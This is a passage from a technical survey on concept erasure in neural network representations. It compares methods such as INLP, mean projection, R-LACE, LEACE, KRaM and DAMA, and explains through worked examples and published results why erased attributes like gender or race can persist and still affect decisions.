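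INLP's weakness is that it can remove much more than the attribute. An example from Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, shows why. Suppose experience and group membership are unrelated, and each is either +1 or −1. A layer's first number is the person's experience, and its second is the sum of experience and group. (The labels "experience" and "group" are added here for illustration.) The table shows what three erasure methods do to the four possible people:

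| Experience | Group | Original | INLP, one round | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | (1, 2) | (1.5, 1.5) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| +1 | −1 | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| −1 | +1 | (−1, 0) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| −1 | −1 | (−1, −2) | (−1.5, −1.5) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

The best classifier subtracts the first number from the second, which gives the group exactly, so INLP removes the direction (−1, 1). The groups still have different averages after this, and a cutoff at 1 classifies three of the four people correctly. A second round leaves everyone at (0, 0), which also erases experience.

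### Mean projection

In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues proposed mean projection, which removes the direction from one group's average to the other's. In the example, that direction is (0, 2), so mean projection sets the second number to zero and leaves the first, experience, unchanged. One projection makes the averages of two groups equal, and n groups require n − 1 projections. In their experiments on gender in word vectors, INLP needed 10 to 15 projections.

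INLP raised the correlation between word-vector similarity and human judgements of word similarity from 0.373 to 0.489, while mean projection left it at 0.373. Haghighatkhah and colleagues got the same improvement by adding random projections after mean projection, so the gain did not come from removing gender.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, ran a similar check on BERT. They erased the grammatical role of each word, which has 41 categories, and measured how well BERT could still predict words. They repeated the test, erasing the same number of random directions instead. BERT's accuracy was 94.1% before any erasure.

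| Method | Projections | Accuracy after erasing grammar | Accuracy after random projections |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| Mean projection | 41 | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| LEACE | 41 | 86.8% | 93.7% |

With INLP, the random projections did even more harm than the targeted ones, so the collapse doesn't show whether BERT needs grammatical information. BERT's layers produce only 768 numbers per word, so 779 projections remove nearly all the information in them. With the other two methods, random projections had almost no effect, so most of the drop can be attributed to the erased directions.

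### R-LACE, a game between a probe and a projection

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, chose the projection by directly optimising against a probe. Their method, R-LACE, solves

min over θ, max over P of Σ loss(zᵢ, θ·Pxᵢ),

where θ is the probe's weights, zᵢ is person i's group and P is a projection that removes k directions. The probe tries to predict the group from the projected representation, and the projection tries to make its best effort as poor as possible.

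The projection P is hard to optimize because it either removes a direction or keeps it, so it can't change in small steps. R-LACE therefore allows partial removal during the search by replacing the set of projection matrices with all their weighted averages, which form a convex set. The search alternates between improving the probe and improving P, and moves P back into the convex set after each step.

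The experiment aimed to erase gender from BERT's vectors for short online biographies while keeping the information needed to predict each person's profession. Always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.5% of the time.

| Method | Directions removed | Accuracy on gender | Accuracy on profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.3% | 79.1% |
| INLP | 1 | 99.0% | 79.1% |
| INLP | 100 | 53.2% | 71.9% |
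| R-LACE | 1 | 52.5% | 78.9% |
| R-LACE | 100 | 52.8% | 77.3% |

Removing one well-chosen direction was enough to prevent linear probes from detecting gender. The earlier finding that gender occupied dozens of directions was therefore partly a result of the way INLP selects directions.

### LEACE and the theorem behind it

Belrose and colleagues explained why removing one direction can be enough to erase an attribute. They proved that no linear probe can beat a constant guess if and only if every group has the same mean representation. A constant guess gives everyone the same prediction, such as a 50% chance of belonging to each group.

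A constant guess does as well as any linear probe if and only if all the groups have the same mean. Common loss functions are convex, so a linear probe's average loss on a group is at least as high as its loss on that group's mean. If the means are equal, the probe gives the same prediction for each mean, and always guessing that prediction would do at least as well as using the probe. If the means differ, one can start from the best constant guess and lower the loss by giving the probe a small weight along the difference between the means.

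This condition holds exactly when every number in the representation has zero covariance with the attribute, or equivalently, when every linear score computed from the representation has the same average in each group. This equivalence explains why mean projection works, although the method was introduced without a proof of this guarantee.

"Beat" refers to the loss, not to accuracy. Suppose groups A and B are equally large. Everyone in B has the value 0, while in A nine people in ten have −1 and one in ten has 9. Both means are 0, so logistic regression, a standard linear probe, learns to give everyone the same score. But a rule that assigns everyone below −0.5 to A and everyone else to B is right 95% of the time. Haghighatkhah and colleagues had warned that a few outliers can distort a mean. They proposed a version based on a kind of median, but that median is too slow to compute exactly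 for representations with hundreds of numbers.

Many maps equalise the means, including one that sends everyone to the same point. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the representation least. Its formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ),

where μ is the overall mean. Reading from right to left:

1. Subtract the mean.
2. Multiply by W, which rescales and mixes the numbers until they are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. This step is called whitening.
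3. Use P to pick out the component that correlates with the attribute.
4. Multiply by W⁺, which reverses the whitening.
5. Subtract the result from the original representation.

For two groups, the formula simplifies to

r(x) = x − d · [d·Σ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [d·Σ⁻¹d],

where d is the difference between the group means and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers vary and correlate (assuming that it can be inverted). The fraction measures how strongly x points to one group, using the same weights as the best least-squares classifier. LEACE then subtracts that amount along d, the direction that mean projection removes.

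In the experience example, d is (0, 2) and the fraction is half the second number minus half the first, so LEACE turns (1, 2) into (1, 1). The second number loses its information about the group but keeps its information about experience, which LEACE recovers from the first number. The mean squared change is 1, compared with 2 for mean projection and 3 for two rounds of INLP.

"Least change" means the smallest average squared distance between the original and edited representations, among all affine maps that equalise the means. Belrose and colleagues proved that LEACE achieves this minimum however one weights the different directions when measuring distance. Erasure only requires the means to be equal, so the subspace the points end up in can be chosen to reduce the change, as it is in LEACE. Earlier researchers had favoured orthogonal projections because these move each point to the nearest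 point in a subspace that is already given.

The smallest change to a representation is not necessarily the smallest change to a model's predictions, since later layers may amplify some directions more than others. It can also move one group further than the other. In the (2, 1) and (0, 1) example, suppose the two numbers are uncorrelated. LEACE then sets the first number to its overall mean, which is 1 if the groups are the same size but 1.8 if group A makes up 90% of the data. In the 90% case, members of group A move by 0.2 on average, and members of the minority by 1.8.

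When every person's group is known, a variant called Oracle LEACE does better still. It subtracts the difference between each group's mean and the overall mean (in the same example, with two equal groups, −1 for everyone in A and +1 for everyone in B). This keeps all the variation within each group, but the method needs the attribute every time the model runs, and supplying it may be impossible or illegal.

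### Erasing at every layer

A later layer may recompute an attribute from information that an earlier erasure missed. Belrose and colleagues therefore applied LEACE at every layer of a language model, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. They fitted LEACE to the layers in order, because each edit changes the inputs to all later layers.

They tested it by erasing parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from Meta's LLaMA 7B. The table shows how well the model then predicted text, in bits per byte (lower is better). SAL (spectral attribute removal) is an earlier method, equivalent to mean projection when there are two groups.

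| Intervention | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Random directions | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 3.16 |

SAL and LEACE both stop linear probes from detecting parts of speech, but SAL sets the component that encodes them to zero and ignores its correlations with the rest of the representation. SAL did far more damage than LEACE, so a researcher who used only SAL would have overestimated how much the model relies on parts of speech. In some models, LEACE made the representations grow from layer to layer until the computation failed. The solution was to mix LEACE with an orthogonal projection wherever LEACE increased the total variance.

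The guarantee is exact only for the data used to fit the eraser. On new data, the group means will differ slightly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the squared difference grows with the number of dimensions and shrinks with the number of examples, so it will be larger when a large model is paired with a small labelled dataset.

### Protecting the information needed for the task

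LEACE doesn't take into account the task the representation is used for. If a disease is more common in one group, the difference between the group means points partly towards the disease, so LEACE removes some of the evidence for it. A variant called SPLINCE also requires the representation's covariance with the correct answer to stay the same. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) expresses LEACE and SPLINCE as special cases of one framework. He and colleagues point out that, for a yes-or-no attribute, a linear model retrained without regularisation makes the same predictions after either method. The extra condition can therefore help only in other settings, such as when the later layers stay fixed.

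He and colleagues instead changed what the eraser has to equalise. Their task was to detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays while hiding whether the patient had a chest tube, which is a treatment for the condition. About 88% of patients with a tube had a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without one. Their method, task-conditional LEACE, equalises the mean representations of patients with and without a tube, separately among those who have a collapsed lung and those who don't. This removes at most two directions, and the finished map needs no labels when it runs.

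Task-conditional LEACE recovered most of the diagnostic performance that linear models had lost under ordinary LEACE. But the representation's overall mean still differs between patients with and without a tube, because their disease rates differ. He et al. prove that when the task and the attribute are associated, a representation whose means match across attribute groups, both overall and within each diagnosis, cannot have a different mean for each diagnosis.

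INLP already had a similar refinement in 2020. In its fairness experiments, each classifier was trained on people from a single randomly chosen profession, because gender might remain predictable among nurses, for example, even when it could not be predicted across the whole dataset.

### Nonlinear and learned erasure

Adversarial training changes the network itself instead of editing a finished representation. As in CutClean, the network and a probe train against each other. The network minimises

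task loss − λ · probe loss,

where λ sets the importance of hiding the attribute. The probe meanwhile minimises its own loss. A common implementation, gradient reversal, flips the sign of the probe's gradient before passing it back to the network, so each update that would help the probe becomes one that hinders it.

The R-LACE paper tested this on the biographies. During training, the probes' accuracy fell close to chance, but the network still encoded gender. New probes trained afterwards predicted it with over 99% accuracy, whether the original probe had been linear or nonlinear.

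Other methods keep the network fixed and learn a nonlinear eraser. *Shielded Representations* (2023) follows INLP's steps, but uses the gradients of a neural network probe to decide what to remove from each representation. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) extends R-LACE's game with kernels, functions that implicitly map the data into a space where curved boundaries become straight. Belrose and colleagues note that erasers fitted with one kernel don't work well against other kernels.

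Basu Roy Chowdhury, Monath and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization*, avoid training against a probe altogether. Their method, KRaM, trains a small network to rearrange the representations, using a measure of how much space a set of vectors occupies:

R(H | K) = ½ log₂ det(I + c · HHᵀ ⊙ K).

Here H contains the new representations, one row per person, c is a constant and ⊙ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. K records how similar two people's attributes are. For categories, its entries are 1 for two people in the same group and 0 otherwise, so R(H | K) is the sum of the space that each group occupies. R(H), without K, measures the space that everyone occupies together. KRaM maximises

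R(H | K) − λ · |R(H) − b|,

where b is the space that the original representations occupied. The first term spreads out the members of each group, and the second keeps the total space about the same, so the groups have to overlap. Without the second term, the whole space could simply expand and leave the groups separable. Because K can contain any degree of similarity, the method also works for continuous attributes such as age, without first sorting people into age bands.

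Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues compared the methods on gender in word vectors, using a nonlinear probe. They also scored how many of each word's nearest neighbours stayed the same, where 1 means all of them and 0.5 is the score random vectors would give.

| Method | Accuracy on gender | Neighbours kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1.00 |
| R-LACE | 95.5% | 0.93 |
| INLP | 86.3% | 0.85 |
| KRaM | 52.6% | 0.65 |

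KRaM hid gender almost completely from this probe, but it also destroyed much of the original structure. That loss matters less if the task doesn't depend on the structure. Erasing race from BERT's representations of tweets lowered the probe's accuracy from 87.7% to 54.0%, but lowered accuracy at predicting sentiment only from 75.5% to 72.4%.

KRaM has no counterpart to LEACE's theorem, so a different probe might still recover the attribute. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical method can hide an attribute from every nonlinear probe without destroying useful information, unless we know in detail how the data was generated. In the worst case, the attribute could be encrypted, and finding it to remove it would be as hard as breaking the encryption.

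### Building the projection into the weights

A linear eraser P can be built into the model's existing weights. If the next layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, then W(Px) = (WP)x, so replacing W with WP gives the same result as applying P first. An affine eraser also adds a constant, which can go into the next layer's bias. One can also project a layer's output by replacing its last weight matrix W with PW. The edited model has the same size and speed as before, and the erasure applies every time it runs.

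Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2023), in *Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation*, used output projection to reduce gender stereotypes in LLaMA. Their method is called DAMA. They gave the model prompts about professions that invite a pronoun, and fitted the difference in probability between "he" and "she" with a simple equation:

P(he) − P(she) = a_s · stereotype + a_f · factual gender + b.

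Human annotators had rated each word for stereotype and factual gender, both from −1 (female) to 1 (male). "Lifeguard", for example, scores 0.6 for stereotype and 0 for factual gender. The coefficient a_s measures how much stereotypes influence the pronoun, and a_f measures the influence of words that are male or female by definition.

Limisiewicz and colleagues chose which layers to edit using causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They ran each prompt normally, ran it again with random noise added to the profession, and then restored the original output of one MLP layer at one position in the noisy run. If this brought back the stereotyped pronoun, the layer could pass on the stereotype. In the 7B model, the strongest effects were in layers 0 to 5 at the profession and in layers 18 to 25 at the last word. They chose the later region because it seemed to carry less factual gender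 information and they expected edits there to generalise better to new professions. They edited layers 21 to 29.

For each of these layers, they worked out what the projection should remove:

1. Run the prompts and record the layer's output at the last word.
2. Search for the outputs that would make the model predict "he", "she" or "they" instead.
3. Use partial least squares, a regression method, to find the directions in the recorded outputs that best predict the gendered ones.
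4. Multiply the layer's output weights by a projection that removes the leading directions, 256 of them in the 7B model.

The table shows the results before and after editing. WinoBias tests how accurately a model works out whom a pronoun refers to. The WinoBias gap is the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between sentences that fit gender stereotypes and sentences that contradict them. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text.

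| Model | Stereotype, a_s | Factual gender, a_f | WinoBias gap | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.235 / −0.005 | 0.320 / 0.038 | 40.3 / 31.5 | 26.1 / 28.9 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.270 / 0.148 | 0.351 / 0.222 | 35.7 / 31.1 | 19.8 / 21.0 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.265 / 0.105 | 0.343 / 0.172 | 36.0 / 26.7 | 20.5 / 19.6 |
| LLaMA 65B | 0.249 / 0.185 | 0.316 / 0.251 | 35.7 / 27.2 | 19.5 / 20.1 |

In the 7B model, DAMA removed almost all of the influence of stereotypes on the next pronoun, but it also removed most of the influence of factual gender, which a model needs to call a king "he". The WinoBias gap shrank much less, so the edit carried over only partly to a different task. One reason may be that DAMA projects only what the edited MLP layers add to the residual stream. Gender information that attention heads or earlier layers added remains there.

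Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025), in *Dual Debiasing*, tried to keep the factual part. They replaced partial least squares with LEACE, which removes the need to choose the number of directions in advance. A further version, 2DAMA, also uses pairs such as "king" and "queen" to identify factual gender, and spares directions that carry too much of it. The table shows how much of each coefficient remained after editing:

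| Model | Version | Stereotype remaining | Factual gender remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | With LEACE | 40% | 49% |
| Llama 2 13B | 2DAMA | 49% | 64% |
| Llama 3 8B | With LEACE | 32% | 47% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2DAMA | 53% | 63% |

2DAMA preserved more factual gender in both models, but also more of the stereotype. Limisiewicz and colleagues prove that LEACE would leave factual gender untouched if the factual and stereotypical signals lay in perpendicular directions and were independent given the representation. They consider this independence unlikely in a real model, and the results suggest that the two signals overlap.

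## Why can an erased attribute still reach the output?

Linear erasure makes the groups' average representations equal at the layer it edits. The representations can still differ between groups in other ways, and later layers may receive the attribute through paths that bypass the edit. Making the averages equal can even cause a prediction to depend on the attribute when it did not before.

### What linear erasure leaves behind

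Suppose a layer produces one number per person. In group A it is −1 for half the people and 1 for the other half, and in group B it is −3 or 3. Both averages are zero, so LEACE and mean projection change nothing. But the next layer needs only two ReLU units to compute

ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|,

which is 1 for everyone in A and 3 for everyone in B. If the network approves people whose result is above 2, it approves all of B and nobody in A.

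Representations from real networks also contain such remnants. He and colleagues applied LEACE to four vision models' representations of CelebA, a collection of 202,599 face photographs labelled with attributes such as smiling. They tested 85 pairs, each consisting of a task and an attribute to hide. On the data used to fit the eraser, a linear probe for the hidden attribute had an AUC of exactly 0.5, as the theorem guarantees. On new photographs, linear probes averaged 0.54 to 0.55, depending on the model, but small nonlinear networks averaged 0.86 to 0.90. Nonlinear layers after an edited layer could pick up the same information.

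*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) gave early evidence that word vectors can retain gender information after treatment meant to remove it. It tested two methods that use a gender direction, such as "he" minus "she". The first sets each neutral word's component along that direction to zero. The second trains new vectors that concentrate gender in a single number, which users can then drop. Gonen and Goldberg took the 1,000 words with the strongest gender associations in the original vectors, excluding words such as "mother" that are gendered by definition. A clustering algorithm given no gender labels split the treated vectors into two groups, which matched the words' original associations 92.5% of the time for the first method and 85.6% for the second. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 words predicted the associations of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy for the first method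 and 96.5% for the second.

Removing one direction hardly changes which words are close to each other. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", so its neighbours act as proxies for gender. Neither method guarantees equal group averages, so some of the remaining gender information may have been linear, and LEACE would have removed that part.

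Training against a nonlinear probe does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018), Elazar and Goldberg trained networks to predict a tweet's sentiment, or whether it mentioned another user, while an adversarial probe tried to predict the author's race, gender or age. The probe's accuracy stayed around 50%, which is chance in their balanced data. They then froze each network and trained a new probe with the same architecture:

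| Task | Attribute | New probe, ordinary training | New probe, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The adversarial probe has to keep adapting to a network that is being trained to defeat it, so its failure doesn't show that the information is gone. For gender and age, adversarial training removed very little. For race, using five adversarial probes lowered the accuracy of new probes only from 56.0% to 54.8%. Rare words may be part of the reason. The tweets from which new probes consistently recovered the author's race contained rarer words, and Elazar and Goldberg suggest that these words appeared too seldom in training for the network to learn to hide what they reveal. Their experiments measured only whether the attribute could be decoded, not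 whether the sentiment predictions used it.

### Classifiers with more than two answers

The final choice between answers is nonlinear, even if every other step after erasure is linear. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) studied what a linear classifier can reveal when it works on erased representations.

A linear yes-or-no classifier is also a linear probe, because its answers can be used as guesses about a person's group. Suppose the two groups are equally large and no linear rule can guess the group with accuracy above 50% + ε. The classifier's approval rates can then differ by at most 2ε, because a larger gap would make its answers more accurate guesses than that. If ε is 1 percentage point, the demographic parity gap is at most 2 points.

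LEACE doesn't provide this guarantee, because it limits how low a probe's loss can go, not how accurate the probe can be. In the earlier example with outliers, LEACE changes nothing, but a classifier that approves everyone above −0.5 approves all of group B and a tenth of group A, so their approval rates differ by 0.9.

With four answers, the classifier can reveal the group completely. Suppose half of group A is at (1, 1) and half at (−1, −1), while half of group B is at (−1, 1) and half at (1, −1). Both averages are (0, 0). A classifier computes four scores and chooses the answer with the highest:

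| Answer | Score | Who gets this answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₁ + x₂ | A, at (1, 1) |
| 2 | −x₁ + x₂ | B, at (−1, 1) |
| 3 | −x₁ − x₂ | A, at (−1, −1) |
| 4 | x₁ − x₂ | B, at (1, −1) |

Each score has the same average in both groups, as the theorem requires, but the answers identify everyone's group. A language model's last layer also chooses the next word from a large vocabulary, so it can sometimes recover an erased attribute even though it is linear. Some earlier work had assumed that a linear layer could not do this.

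Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on BERT's representations of short biographies after removing gender with R-LACE. Classifiers trained to distinguish two professions revealed little about gender. Classifiers with four to eight classes could reveal it almost completely, but they had been trained to do so, and their classes did not represent professions. The experiment therefore shows that multiclass classifiers can leak an erased attribute, but not that ordinary ones usually do.

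### Removing the wrong direction

INLP and similar methods assume that a probe's weights point in the direction that encodes the attribute. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that this assumption can be false even when part of the representation reveals the attribute perfectly and contains nothing else. Their proof concerns max-margin probes, which put the boundary as far as possible from the nearest points. Logistic regression approaches the same solution when trained long enough on groups that a linear boundary can separate.

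In a small example of what can go wrong, a network represents each person with two numbers. The first describes their professional background, and the second is positive for women and negative for men. A classifier labels people as engineers if their first number is positive, so it ignores gender.

| Person | Original | After removing the probe's direction |
|---|---|---|
| Woman 1 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
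| Woman 2 | (1, 3) | (−1, 1) |
| Woman 3 | (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) |
| Man 1 | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Man 2 | (1, −3) | (2, −2) |
| Man 3 | (−1, −3) | (1, −1) |

A probe that used only the second number would classify everyone correctly, and the nearest people, Woman 1 and Man 1, would be at a distance of 1 from the boundary. But these two also differ in their first number, so giving both numbers equal weight increases the smallest distance to 1.41. The probe therefore uses the direction (1, 1).

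After the projection, the first number is zero or negative for every woman and zero or positive for every man. The unchanged classifier now labels two men and no women as engineers, and Woman 2 and Man 3 have swapped labels. A second round of INLP would leave everyone at (0, 0), erasing professional background too. Mean projection does better here because the direction it removes, (1, 7), is closer to the true gender direction, and nobody's first number changes sign.

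Kumar and colleagues tested this on trained networks that could not have learned to rely on the unwanted concept, because each network's training examples all had the same value of it. INLP should therefore not have changed their predictions. One task was to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "nobody". INLP eventually reduced accuracy to the level of guessing whenever the concept was correlated with the correct answer in the data given to INLP. On two Twitter tasks, with gender and race as the concepts, accuracy fell below 60%.

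Stopping INLP early can leave a classifier more dependent on the concept than it was at the start. In a synthetic task, the classifier had to detect number words, and the concept was sentence length. When the two labels matched in 80% of examples, at the stage where accuracy first dropped, changing the length shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points. Adversarial training also made a classifier that had ignored the concept start using it.

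Kumar and colleagues saw accuracy drop after INLP in models that did not rely on the erased attribute, although researchers often take such a drop as evidence that a model did rely on it.

### Routes around the edit

In a simple chain of layers, all information about the input has to pass through the edited layer, but in a transformer, some of it can bypass the edit. Suppose an engineer erases gender from the last token position after layer 10 of a model that screens résumés. The activations at the applicant's first name may still encode gender, and an attention head in layer 11 can copy it to the last position.

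Editing every position in layer 10 blocks that route, but later layers can still rebuild the attribute from traces of it that remain encoded nonlinearly. This is a reason to edit every layer, as concept scrubbing does. Editing only the outputs of selected components, as DAMA does, leaves even more routes open.

An eraser can also miss proxies that are absent from the data used to fit it. For example, an engineer might fit an eraser to sentences that state a patient's race and then use it on notes that mention only an interpreter. In the medical models described earlier, Hu and colleagues found that explicit statements and indirect hints led to different directions and different neurons, so the eraser might leave the hints largely intact.

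Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, measured how the effect of an edit depends on its depth in image classifiers that rely on misleading cues. In the Waterbirds dataset, most water birds appear against water and most land birds against land, so a classifier can learn to use the background. In UrbanCars, both the background and a second object in the scene are misleading. Wang and Lu ran each classifier on an image and on a copy with the cue removed or replaced. Then, one layer at a time, they used activation patching to replace the original run's activations at the cue's location with those from the copy.

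For each layer, they calculated how much of the cue's effect the replacement had undone:

(original score − score after replacement) / (original score − score without the cue),

where the score is the classifier's support for its original answer. A value of 1 means that the replacement works as well as removing the cue from the image, and 0 means that it does nothing.

Replacement worked in early layers but not in later ones, a change that Wang and Lu call "evidence lock-in". Lock-in occurred in 86% to 93% of cases, depending on the dataset and model, typically 57% to 66% of the way through the network. In most cases, the cue's information had begun to spread to other locations before lock-in.

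Some loss of control is expected, because replacing activations at one location cannot remove information that has already moved elsewhere. When Wang and Lu enlarged the replaced area, lock-in came later but remained common. Lock-in therefore means that a correction at the cue's original location comes too late, not that the cue's effect has become irreversible.

Their remedy, Evidence Reset, chooses a layer before lock-in for each image. A small trained network fills in the activations at the cue's location from the surrounding ones, and the rest of the classifier then runs as usual. The table shows accuracy on the group of images where each classifier did worst, such as water birds on land:

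| Method | Waterbirds | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 75.8% | 47.7% |
| Reset at the best single layer | 91.4% | 73.9% |
| Evidence Reset | 93.8% | 77.3% |

Evidence Reset also moved the predictions closer to those for images without the cue. The remaining distance was 14% of the original on Waterbirds and 17% on UrbanCars, compared with 27% and 30% for the best single layer.

LEACE, a concept erasure method, fits one transformation to a whole dataset, applies it to every input, and succeeds if linear probes can no longer recover the concept. Evidence Reset instead reconstructs part of one image's representation, and succeeds if the prediction matches the one the classifier would have made without the cue. This criterion tests influence on the output more directly, but the method requires a mask showing where the cue is and training images with the cue removed. Signs of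 sex or race in a face or an X-ray may not have clear boundaries, and Wang and Lu did not test any protected attributes.

### When the attribute predicts the correct answer

Some of the information an eraser should remove may be needed for accurate predictions. Suppose two groups are equally large, and 70% of group A and 40% of group B would repay a loan. A lender whose decisions are independent of group approves the same share r of each. Its error rate is then at least |0.7 − r| in group A and at least |0.4 − r| in group B. These add up to at least 0.3, so the average error rate is at least 15%.

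A lender that approves 55% of each group reaches this limit if it otherwise makes no mistakes. For every 100 people in each group, it rejects 15 in A who would repay and approves 15 in B who would not. A network that is 90% accurate on this population after erasure exceeds the limit, so its decisions still depend on the group, regardless of a probe's results.

Matching the groups' averages can also create a new dependence on the attribute. For example, a score could be 1 for a collapsed lung and 0 otherwise, whether or not the patient has a chest tube. In the chest X-rays that He and colleagues studied, this score would average 0.88 for patients with a tube and 0.11 for the rest. Subtracting 0.77 from the score of everyone with a tube would equalise the averages, but a patient with a collapsed lung would then score 0.23 with a tube and still 1 without one.

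He and colleagues observed a similar shift in practice. They trained linear models to detect a collapsed lung before and after applying LEACE, and measured how well the models distinguished patients with the condition from patients who had neither the condition nor a tube:

| Patients with a collapsed lung | AUC before LEACE | AUC after LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| With a tube | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| Without a tube | 0.89 | 0.81 |

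After erasure, the tube still affected the prediction, but it made the condition harder to detect instead of easier. Nonlinear models' overall AUC fell only slightly after LEACE, from 0.92 to 0.90. Among patients with the same diagnosis, a nonlinear attacker could still tell who had a tube, with an AUC of 0.77.

Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2023), in *Information-Theoretic Bounds on The Removal of Attribute-Specific Bias From Neural Networks*, give a general limit that applies to any method, linear or not. With X for the representation, Y for the correct answer and Z for the attribute, it is

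I(X; Y) ≤ I(X; Z) + H(Y | Z).

The left side is how much the representation X reveals about the correct answer Y. H(Y | Z) is the uncertainty about Y that remains once the group Z is known. The bound follows because X reveals at least as much about Y and Z together as about Y alone, and the information it gives about both equals I(X; Z) + I(X; Y | Z). The last term cannot exceed H(Y | Z), since X cannot remove more uncertainty about Y than remains once Z is known.

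If the attribute determines the correct answer, H(Y | Z) is zero, and a representation that contains no information about the attribute contains none about the answer either. When the association is weaker, the bound can be very loose. In the loan example, the total uncertainty about repayment is 0.99 bits and H(Y | Z) is 0.93 bits, so the representation could still contain up to 0.93 bits of information about repayment after complete erasure. The 85% limit on accuracy is therefore much more informative.

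Li and colleagues tested six methods for removing an attribute's influence during training. In their first experiment, each handwritten digit had its own colour in the training images and random colours in the test images. Earlier studies had varied the training colours enough that colour did not fully reveal the digit. As Li and colleagues reduced this variation, every method eventually did no better than ordinary training.

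They then trained networks to predict blond hair in CelebA and high income in the Adult census data, with sex as the attribute. In the most extreme versions, they removed every exception to the pattern, so all the women in the CelebA training images were blond and none of the men were. The test data contained as many exceptions as typical cases:

| Measure | CelebA, ordinary training | CelebA, six methods | Adult, ordinary training | Adult, six methods |
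|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all test cases | 66.1% | 63.2–66.8% | 50.6% | 50.1–50.8% |
| Accuracy, exceptions only | 33.9% | 29.1–33.9% | 1.2% | 0.4–1.4% |
| Information about sex | 0.57 | 0.55–0.57 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The information is measured in nats, and 0.69 nats equals one bit, which is enough to identify a person's sex. None of the methods removed much of the information. Li and colleagues suggest this is because the training objectives give more weight to accuracy than to removing the attribute.

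The bound explains why a network cannot do well on the training data while removing all information about sex. It does not fully explain the poor test results, because the training data also left it unclear whether the target was hair colour or sex. When Li and colleagues put enough exceptions back into the training data, the methods began to remove information about sex and to outperform ordinary training.

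## Does erasing the attribute remove its effect on decisions?

Even if a probe can no longer recover the attribute after erasure, the model's decisions may not have changed. The direct test is to run the model on the edited representation and compare its decisions with the original ones. An equally large edit unrelated to the attribute should not have the same effect. Researchers developed this kind of test on grammar before applying it to race and gender.

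### Amnesic probing and its controls

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, erased one property at a time from the representations that BERT uses to predict words. If BERT relies on a property, its predictions should get worse without it. They erased with INLP and added two controls:

- Remove the same number of random directions instead. If this does as much harm, the drop in accuracy is no evidence that BERT used the property.
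- After the erasure, attach the correct value of the property to each word's representation and retrain the layers that follow. If accuracy does not recover, the erasure removed other information as well.

Before any erasure, BERT predicted 94% of words correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Accuracy of always guessing the commonest value | Directions removed | Word prediction after erasure | Word prediction after random removal |
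|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Word class, fine | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Word class, coarse | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Phrase boundaries were easy to detect with a probe, yet erasing this information did not hurt word prediction. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage that erasure did to word prediction (0.085), although six cases are too few to estimate a correlation well. The result for phrases also depends on the set-up. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words from BERT, as in its training, erasing phrase ends lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, while erasing random directions lowered it by 0.4.

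Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated the test in 2025 for grammatical role and both kinds of word class. Random projections did more harm than INLP in two of the three cases, grammatical role (described earlier) and fine word classes. These are their results for word classes:

| Method | Fine: directions | Fine: after erasure | Fine: after random removal | Coarse: directions | Coarse: after erasure | Coarse: after random removal |
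|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 765 | 14.6% | 4.9% | 240 | 73.0% | 90.2% |
| Mean projection | 45 | 65.4% | 93.9% | 12 | 86.9% | 94.1% |
| LEACE | 45 | 71.0% | 94.0% | 12 | 90.2% | 94.0% |

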